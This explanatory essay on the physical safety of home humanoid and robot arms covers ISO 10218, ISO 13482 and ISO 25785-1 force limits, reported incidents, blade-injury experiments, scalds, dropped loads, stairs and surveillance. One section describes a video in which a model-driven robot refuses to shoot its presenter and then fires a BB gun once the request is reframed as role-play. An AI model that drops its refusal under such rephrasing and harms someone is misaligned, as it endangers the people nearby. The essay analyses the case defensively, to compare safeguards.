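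On 21 March, a robot dancing in a cordoned-off area in China's Shaanxi province swung its arm into a boy's face. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) says the robot was probably a Unitree G1, and that it continued its routine after handlers pulled it away. The article also mentions an elderly woman in Macau who needed hospital treatment earlier that month after a Unitree robot frightened her.

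A video that circulated in early June showed a G1 in a clown wig kicking a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), the boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff were slow to react.

Nobody has published the force of that kick. If the leg hit like a 3-kilogram object moving at 4 metres per second, it carried 24 joules, nearly 80 times the energy of a Class I arm at its limits. With ISO/TS 15066's figures for an adult's abdomen, the formula gives a force of about 670 newtons. That is three times the adult limit for a brief blow, and no comparable limit exists for a child.

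NDTV also describes a school sports day in Xinjiang a month earlier, where a robot tripped, fell and kept throwing kung-fu kicks from the ground. A fallen robot is therefore not safe until something removes power from its motors, and once it is lying down, safe torque off is again the right response.

Humanoid makers told The Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by a humanoid. This is some evidence of safety, but few humanoids have worked close to the public, and many of those that do are lighter models. The robot that slapped the boy in Shaanxi weighed 35 kilograms, and an 80-kilogram robot could have hurt him much more by falling on him.

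### Which standards apply

ISO 10218 excludes consumer products, so its Class I thresholds and its requirements for safety functions do not apply to a home humanoid. General product-safety law does apply, but it typically requires a product to be safe without setting a numerical force limit.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need power to stay upright. It covers bipedal, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. An expert group chose this scope because it could not agree on what counts as a humanoid. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that robots vary too much in their number of arms, legs and wheels.

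Work on the standard officially began in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, in which committee members comment on the text before a wider vote. Franklin gave May 2028 as the target for publication. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months of October 2026, so many could be working outside them before the standard is published.

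The standard will not cover homes, because ISO limits it to industrial environments, meaning workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose travel speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that a remote worker steers the whole time, even in a factory. Part 1 covers only the robot, and Part 2 is to cover how an installer fits it into a workplace.

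For other settings, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements and robots that carry people. It excludes toys and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. This cutoff only defines the standard's scope and does not indicate a safe speed, since an 80-kilogram robot moving that fast would have more than 1,200 joules of kinetic energy.

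ISO 13482 sets no single limit on force or contact speed for all the robots it covers. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, set acceptable limits for the robot's intended use, and make any safety function that enforces them reliable enough. This flexibility is reasonable for a standard that covers both walking aids and household servant robots, but two certified robots may hit with very different forces. ISO has also drafted a revision that extends the standard to service robots more generally, so comparing certificates involves checking which edition each one refers to.

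In North America, UL 3300 covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. It addresses fire, electric shock and mechanical hazards. As with ISO 13482, a buyer cannot tell from a certificate alone how hard the robot can press.

### What home humanoids document

Makers of home and hobby humanoids mostly advertise what their robots can lift and how they move. Unitree lists a maximum knee torque of 90 newton-metres for the basic G1 and an arm payload of about 2 kilograms. If the shin is 30 centimetres long, that knee could push the foot forward with about 300 newtons, so the arm payload alone could mislead readers about how much force the robot can exert.

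The more expensive developer version of the G1 has stronger knees and lets the owner's programs command individual joints. Research laboratories want this control, but such programs bypass any speed limit in Unitree's standard walking software.

1X has done more than most companies to reduce the harm a humanoid's body can do. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, has a soft cover and moves its joints through tendons. Because it is light, it hits and falls with less force than a typical humanoid. But 1X advertises that NEO can lift around 70 kilograms, which takes almost 690 newtons, nearly five times the limit for sustained force on a person's chest. NEO may not be able to push that hard in every direction or posture. If it can in some, a trapped person depends on a configured force limit rather than a physical one.

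The headline specifications of these two robots omit the maximum contact force, the performance level of the function that enforces that limit, and how the robot comes down when someone presses the emergency stop. A buyer can weigh the robot, measure its height and estimate its fall energy in a minute, but measuring how hard it can squeeze requires a force gauge and a program that commands full torque.

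## Harms that remain possible within the limits

ISO wrote its contact limits for blunt surfaces pressing on or striking a body. The limits do not cover harm from things the robot might pick up, switch on or tip over. Burning gas, boiling water and falling objects can all release far more energy than an arm's motors supply, and the robot may need to apply only a few newtons to release it.

### Blades and points

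A Class I robot's maximum force of 50 newtons stays just within the pressure limit for the face when it is spread over half a square centimetre. If the robot holds a dull knife with an edge a twentieth of a millimetre wide, and 1 centimetre of that edge touches the skin, the same force acts on only 0.005 square centimetres. The pressure is then 10,000 newtons per square centimetre, about 90 times the face limit. To stay within the limit, the arm could press with no more than 0.55 newtons, roughly the weight of an egg, which is too little to slice bread.

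Pressure on such a small area is hard to measure, so forensic researchers usually measure the force at which a blade breaks the skin. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger cite averages of 76.5 newtons for bare skin and 173.2 newtons through three layers of typical clothing in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. A sharp knife may need much less force. In one forensic test, a sharp knife pierced artificial silicone skin at 15 newtons, and at over 40 newtons through a T-shirt and two sweatshirts. Experiments in *How sharp is sharp?* showed that the roundness of a kitchen knife's tip strongly affects how easily it penetrates.

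A 50-newton limit would therefore stop some blades but not others, and a moving arm can briefly exceed its static force. If a Class I arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms hit the abdomen of someone standing against a wall while moving at full speed, the peak force would be about 56 newtons, based on ISO's stiffness figure for the abdomen, even without the motor's push. The 140-newton limit for sustained contact with a hand is more than nine times the force the sharp knife needed.

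The DLR team behind the blunt crash tests also tested the same robot, the Lightweight Robot III, with blades. *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) describes what the team believed were the first such experiments in robotics on biological tissue. *Soft-tissue injury in robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2010) adds an analysis of medical and forensic data. Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* lists the tools as a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver, and the targets as a block of silicone and the leg of a dead pig. The researchers glued each tool into a rigid mounting so that a loose handle could not soften the push.

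In the first silicone tests, the arm carried the kitchen knife at 0.25 metres per second, the speed that ISO 10218 then recommended for robots near people. The program's target position was 80 millimetres inside the silicone block. Without collision detection, the knife went in 35 millimetres and the force reached 220 newtons.

The motors supplied nearly all the energy that caused this damage. If the force rose steadily, pushing the knife in took about 3.9 joules, while an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms has only 0.13 joules of kinetic energy at that speed. Slowing the arm further would hardly have changed the depth, but a motor limited to 50 newtons would have stopped after about 8 millimetres. In a body, the knife would probably go deeper than this estimate suggests, because skin provides much of the resistance and a blade that has broken through it can continue with less force.

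DLR also filmed the arm stabbing meat at 0.64 metres per second. *Are You Still Doubting Collaborative Robot Safety???* (Bélanger-Barrette, 2015), a blog post for the gripper maker Robotiq, describes the video. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into the meat. With detection, they went in very slightly or not at all. Slicing movements with the kitchen knife and the scalpel also made deep cuts only when detection was off. According to Gizmodo, the researchers thought the deep cuts could have been lethal on a living person. They eventually ran the test on a volunteer's arm with detection on.

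Collision detection can limit how deep a blade cuts, even though it cannot soften a blow to the head, because the blade takes longer to cause injury. Force on a forehead peaks within about 6 milliseconds, but a blade moving at 0.25 metres per second takes at least 140 milliseconds to go 35 millimetres deep, and the robot can stop or pull back in that time. *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) therefore assessed countermeasures by how much they reduced the injury.

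Bélanger-Barrette concluded from the video that even a sharp tool need not penetrate soft tissue if the robot's force threshold is low enough. This holds only while collision detection is running, and an owner who can replace the detection software can reproduce the deep stabs shown in the other half of the video. A force limit in a separate safety controller would still apply after a change of model, but an installer who set it at 115 newtons to protect hands from blunt clamping would leave more than enough force for a stab. On an arm like the UR20, the force function's tolerance alone is 25 newtons, which is more than the sharp knife needed.

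### Tools with edges but no blade

Many objects that robots handle have corners or edges but are not sharp. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, tested what these do to a trapped finger. They dropped weights of about 0.5 to 8 kilograms at 0.2 to 2 metres per second onto pig dew claws and chicken drumsticks, which stood in for human fingers. Each weight ended in an aluminium wedge, a corner or a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick, with only slightly smoothed edges. After the impact, they examined each sample's skin, then cut the sample open to look for damage to muscle and bone.

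The table gives the average peak forces at which dents and cuts appeared in the skin over 468 impacts.

| Shape | Dent, pig (N) | Cut, pig (N) | Dent, chicken (N) | Cut, chicken (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 498 | 1,279 | 77 | 93 |
| Corner | 197 | 496 | 32 | 78 |
| Sheet | 350 | 860 | 19 | 94 |

Pig skin needed 6 to 14 times as much force to cut as chicken skin, partly because slaughterhouses heat it, which makes it tougher. Chicken skin is at most about 1.5 millimetres thick, compared with 2.3 millimetres on the back of a human hand. The force needed to cut human skin probably lies between the two results. The 140-newton limit for sustained contact with a hand also lies between them, so these tests cannot establish whether that limit would prevent cuts.

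The speed results are more useful. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that contact without open wounds or damage to muscle or bone seems feasible below 0.5 metres per second, and at up to 1 metre per second if the effective mass is low enough. They then used a real arm to push a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second, and the edge of a circuit board at 0.2, into trapped pig claws. In 29 hits on the bone, they recorded 21 dents and no cuts. In separate pendulum tests, where the pig feet were free to recoil, injuries were also unlikely below 0.5 metres per second at the effective masses typical of light arms.

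A Class I robot moves at half that speed, which is encouraging for tasks such as driving screws. But the drop tests included only three repeats of each combination of mass, speed and shape at each point of impact, too few for statistics. After the blow, the weights pressed on the samples with only 6 to 36 newtons. The tests did not cover an owner's program that could keep pressing a screwdriver into a trapped hand with 50 newtons, or with several hundred on a stronger arm.

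### Keeping blades out of the gripper

An inherent limit on force makes a stab shallower, but any robot arm strong enough to be useful is still dangerous with a sharp knife. Restricting the tool works better. For example, a fixed guard that exposes only 5 millimetres of a blade limits a cut to about that depth, however hard the arm pushes. A robot that chops vegetables could feed them into a closed cutter instead of holding a knife. Knives with rounded tips are cheap and make stabbing harder, although they can still slice.

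A manufacturer could also replace the robot's fingers with a coupling that fits only approved tools. Most home robots are unlikely to have one, because their hands are meant to pick up many different things, including knives. For robots with hands, locking the knife drawer may improve safety more than adding another sensor.

The Class I criteria do not cover the tool. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that extra criteria could help identify low-risk uses that are safe by design. Requiring a guarded tool would be one sensible criterion.

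### Tools that extend the arm

The tip of the hypothetical half-metre arm moves at 1 metre per second. If the arm holds a half-metre rod straight out, the end of the rod is twice as far from the joint and moves at 2 metres per second. The end of the rod may travel 50 centimetres before a person begins to react, instead of 25. The rod can also hit someone standing beyond the arm's own reach.

A light rod doesn't make a blunt blow twice as hard. The motor's push at the end of the rod is only 30 newtons, half of its push at the gripper. The effective mass there is a quarter as large, 1 kilogram instead of 4, so the arm's kinetic energy stays at 2 joules. By the formula behind the ISO limits, the peak force on a clamped body part does not change either:

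```
at the gripper:     F = 1 m/s × √(4 kg × k)
at the rod's end:   F = 2 m/s × √(1 kg × k)
```

The force on a face that is free to recoil rises from almost 400 newtons to about 490, because the head has less time to move away.

Weight at the end of the rod matters more. A half-kilogram hammer head moving at 2 metres per second adds 1 joule to the 2 joules the arm already carries. Haddadin and colleagues cite 2.52 joules per square centimetre as the point at which blunt impact injures tissue, though bruises appear below that. The combined 3 joules would exceed this threshold if delivered through a corner with an area of 1 square centimetre, but would stay well below it if spread over a hammer face of 5 square centimetres.

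When a robot's wrist turns, the end of a long tool moves faster than the gripper holding it. Suppose the gripper's tip is 10 centimetres from the wrist and moves at 0.25 metres per second. The end of a half-metre rod held in the gripper is 60 centimetres from the wrist, so it moves at 1.5 metres per second. A safety controller that monitors speed at the gripper's tip would measure only 0.25 metres per second. The installer can enter the tool's real length in the controller's settings, but that length will be wrong if the robot later picks up something longer, such as a broom.

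A limit on how fast each joint turns is more dependable than a speed limit at a single point, because it does not change with the tool. The designer would have to set it for the longest object the robot is likely to hold. A weak gripper also helps. Holding that hammer level by the end of its handle takes about 2.5 newton-metres of torque. Two small rubber pads squeezing with 50 newtons might resist less than 1 newton-metre, so the hammer would swing down between them.

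### Hot liquids and dropped loads

A quarter of a litre of tea at 80°C holds about 45,000 joules more heat than it would at body temperature, roughly 145,000 times the kinetic energy of a Class I arm at its limits. Lifting a mug of it takes perhaps 5 newtons. A kettle holding 1.5 litres of boiling water weighs about 25 newtons, half the force a Class I arm can exert.

Limits on force do little to prevent scalds from hot liquids. A speed limit makes accidental spills less likely, because a slow arm accelerates its load gently, but it doesn't stop a program that commands the arm to tip the mug. Protection has to come from the temperature of the liquid or the design of its container. Water at 60°C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, and at 70°C in about one. A thermostatic valve that mixes in cold water can keep tap water well below those temperatures without any connection to the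 robot. A tight lid with a small opening limits how fast a drink can pour out. For boiling water, the simplest precaution is to keep the kettle where the robot can't reach it.

A robot that stays within its limits can still cause harm by dropping something, because gravity supplies the energy. A 2-kilogram pan falling 1.2 metres gains about 24 joules, more than 70 times a Class I arm's energy, and lands at almost 5 metres per second. The arm can drop the pan without moving, and the safety controller cannot stop the pan once it leaves the gripper.

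Cutting power can make a gripper drop its load if the gripper needs electricity to stay closed. Designers can use a spring or a self-locking screw to hold the jaws shut. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a Class I arm whose gripper holds its load with a reliability of performance level d, while the arm's stop reaches only level b. The level d rating covers faults, but a hostile program can still command the gripper to open. Some jaws close more tightly as the load pulls on them, like ice tongs, and a designer could make such a gripper too weak to open while the load hangs from it.

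The arm's strength and reach also limit this hazard. A 50-newton arm cannot lift more than about 5 kilograms. If an arm can raise a 1-kilogram object only to table height, the object will hit the floor with at most about 7 joules when dropped. That could still injure a toddler, but a heavy pan falling from a high shelf has far more energy.

### Switches, valves and triggers

Many dangerous actions take no more force than everyday chores. The figures below are rough, and individual products vary widely.

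| Action | Typical force (N) |
|---|---|
| Touching a control panel or a phone screen | Less than 1 |
| Putting a tablet in a cup | Less than 1 |
| Pressing a light switch | 3–5 |
| Pushing in and turning a cooker knob | 10–20 |
| Pushing open an interior door | Up to about 22 |
| Pulling a gun's trigger | 10–50 |

An arm limited to 50 newtons can cause nearly all of these harms, and one allowed to press with 140 newtons has more than enough force. A lower limit would not solve the problem, because harmful and useful actions can require the same force. Giving someone the wrong tablet takes as much force as giving them the right one, and an arm too weak to turn a cooker on would also be too weak to turn it off.

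A robot with an inherent limit of 50 newtons could still turn some household gas and water valves, though an old, stiff one may need more force. Corrosion is not a reliable safeguard, but designers could deliberately use the same principle, for example by fitting a cupboard with a latch that takes 80 newtons to open. That would keep the robot out, but the latch may also be too stiff for a frail person, who might be the one who most needs what is inside.

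Appliances can limit the harm without identifying whether a robot, a child or a forgetful adult is at the controls. A flame-failure device on a gas burner closes the valve when the flame goes out, so turning the knob without lighting the gas releases only a little. An induction hob heats very little without a suitable pan, and a timer can switch it off. A locked dispenser filled by a pharmacist can release one dose at the right time, though the robot could still carry that dose to the wrong person. For medicines where one mistake would be dangerous, a person should check the name and the dose.

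A robot allowed enough force to open interior doors can probably also let someone into the building. A front-door lock whose key is kept out of the robot's reach prevents this better than a software rule against opening the door. Likewise, a locked safe keeps guns away from the robot, whereas a force limit low enough to stop it from pulling any trigger would make it almost useless.

### The BB-gun video

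Late in 2025, the YouTube channel InsideAI published a video in which a humanoid robot called Max fires a BB gun at the presenter. A language model supplied the robot's replies. The presenter first asks the robot to shoot him, and it refuses on safety grounds. He then asks it to play a robot that wants to shoot him. It soon fires and hits him in the chest, apparently without seriously injuring him.

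The scene shows how a refusal differs from a physical limit. The robot held the gun throughout the conversation and was strong enough to pull the trigger. If the video shows what it appears to, the model's refusal was the only safeguard against the shot. Rephrasing a request is a well-known way to get past a language model's refusals, and it requires no access to the robot's software.

The video is much weaker evidence about what the model controlled, because it is edited entertainment and does not establish how the model's words led to an aimed shot. Another program could have started a prepared movement when the model agreed, or a person could have operated the arm remotely. Viewers also can't tell how many attempts the scene took. The scene does not show that the model wanted to harm anyone, because the presenter arranged the gun, the target and the role.

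The gun supplied the energy of the shot, so the robot could have fired it with its arm almost motionless. A 0.2-gram plastic pellet at 100 metres per second carries 1 joule, over three times as much as a Class I arm at its limits. The pellet's 6-millimetre diameter concentrates this energy to about 3.5 joules per square centimetre, which is why pellets leave bruises and can destroy an eye. A shot from a firearm would have carried several hundred times as much energy and might have needed little more force on the trigger.

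A lower limit on speed or force would therefore not have changed the outcome. Keeping the robot's hand empty would have changed it, and giving the robot fingers too thick to fit inside the trigger guard might have.

### Pressure that lasts and people who cannot move away

The pain tests behind the pressure limits ended as soon as the volunteer pressed a button, so they do not show what the same pressure does after ten minutes or several hours. The smallest blood vessels are commonly said to begin closing at 32 millimetres of mercury, or about 0.43 newtons per square centimetre. The peak-pressure limit for the face is more than 250 times as high. A healthy person shifts position long before poor circulation damages the skin, but someone who is paralysed or heavily sedated may be unable to move or feel pain.

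Obstructed breathing is the most urgent of these harms. Pressure on the throat or chest, or soft material over the nose and mouth, can stop a person from breathing at forces that would be harmless on their arm. The Mainz data include no safe force for the larynx. A robot arm's shape and softness do not help much either, since padding fits more closely around a face.

The most helpful limit in these cases is on how long the arm can keep pressing. A safety controller could remove the force after a second or two of contact, if it can detect light contact reliably. Cutting power may not be enough when brakes or high gear ratios hold the arm in place. A joint that a trapped person can push back by hand, or a spring that lifts the arm when power fails, would help more. For someone who cannot push at all, the robot should rest out of reach of the bed, with a hard stop that keeps the arm from extending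 over the bed.

A robot can also trap a person without pressing on them. If an 80-kilogram robot stops in a doorway with its wheels locked, sliding it across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 takes about 470 newtons. Many adults could not push that hard, and an old person almost certainly couldn't. The robot is not moving or pressing on anyone, so it satisfies every contact limit. Sliding a 10-kilogram robot would take about 59 newtons, so low weight helps here as well as in collisions. Wheels that turn freely when the power is off also help, and a second exit or a door that opens outwards helps whatever the robot weighs.

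A small push can be much more dangerous near stairs than in the middle of a room. If a 70-kilogram adult stands with their centre of mass 7 centimetres in front of the backs of their heels and does not react, a steady push of about 37 newtons at a height of 1.3 metres is enough to tip them backwards. On a level floor, most people would take a step and recover. At the top of a staircase, there may be no floor to step onto, and a fall of 2.5 metres releases about 1,700 joules.

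If a robot is about to push someone near stairs, a low speed limit gives the person time to brace or step aside, which may be enough for an alert adult. Force limits have to be very low to prevent the push altogether. Keeping the robot away from the stairs is more reliable. A fixed arm could be mounted where it can't reach the landing, and a gate could keep a mobile robot off it. A software map that marks the stairs as forbidden would not protect against an owner who can replace it.

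### Spying, threats and refusing to help

A home robot usually carries cameras and microphones into rooms where few people would install them. It might also build a detailed map of the home and record when each person sleeps. Limits on force, speed and power don't prevent this, because it requires neither physical contact nor strong motors.

The distinction between inherent and configured limits also applies to information. A no-recording setting is a configured limit, because an owner's program can bypass it. Inherent limits include a lens cover closed by hand, a switch that disconnects the microphone's wiring, and leaving out the microphone altogether. An indicator lamp wired to the camera's power supply warns people nearby but doesn't prevent recording.

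Slowing the robot's internet connection limits how much video it can send, but does little to stop it from sending transcripts of what people say. An hour of compressed video may need about a gigabyte, but a transcript of everything one person says in a day might fit into 100 kilobytes. Even a link that carries only 1,000 bits per second could send that in under 15 minutes. Keeping the robot out of bedrooms and bathrooms limits the information it can collect, provided that the doors are closed and the robot can't open them.

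A robot can frighten people by following them, blocking their way or threatening them through its loudspeaker. Hardware limits help a little with threats of violence, because a person who knows that the arm is weak has less to fear from it, but they do not help against a threat to publish private recordings. An off switch that any resident can reach, including those who do not own the robot, helps in both cases.

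A robot can also cause harm by failing to help. Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot could trivially satisfy the safety standards if its operator kept it switched off. An idle robot mainly costs money in a factory, but it may be dangerous for a person who relies on it to bring water or call for help after a fall. Lower force and speed limits cannot prevent this harm, and they may rule out some of the help that the person needs. The person would depend less on the robot if they had an alarm pendant that works without it and regular visits from someone else.

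### How much a weak robot adds

People can already cause these harms without a robot. Anyone who can load a hostile program onto a robot in a kitchen can probably pick up the knife themselves. An adult is faster and stronger than a Class I arm, and adapts much better if the victim runs away. Cheap devices can cause several of the other harms. A hidden camera is easier to buy than a humanoid, a smart plug lets someone in another country switch on an appliance, and small battery-powered gadgets can press a button on command.

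A weak robot arm with a knife gives an owner who wants to attack someone in the same room little that they did not already have. It would make sense to spend more on locking up knives than on making the robot even weaker, since a lock also protects against attacks by people.

Someone who takes over a household robot can turn a cooker knob from a distance, perhaps while everyone is asleep, without exceeding the robot's force, speed or power limits. A person who wants to turn the knob by hand has to enter the home and risk being seen. A mobile robot with hands can also use doors, taps, cookers and medicine bottles that have no electronics, whereas a smart plug controls only the appliance plugged into it. Copying a hostile program to a thousand homes may take little more work than writing it for one.

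The comparison with a malicious person also leaves out mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 home robots each operate ten appliances a day, and their shared model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 operations. The robots would make one dangerous error a day without anyone intending harm. Human helpers make mistakes too, but a faulty software update can introduce the same fault into every robot overnight. A hob that switches itself off limits the harm in both cases.

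The risk a robot adds depends partly on who lives with it. An able-bodied adult can walk away from an arm limited to 50 newtons of force, switch it off or move it out of the kitchen. A person who can't get out of bed needs somebody else to do those things, and may have the robot because nobody else is there.
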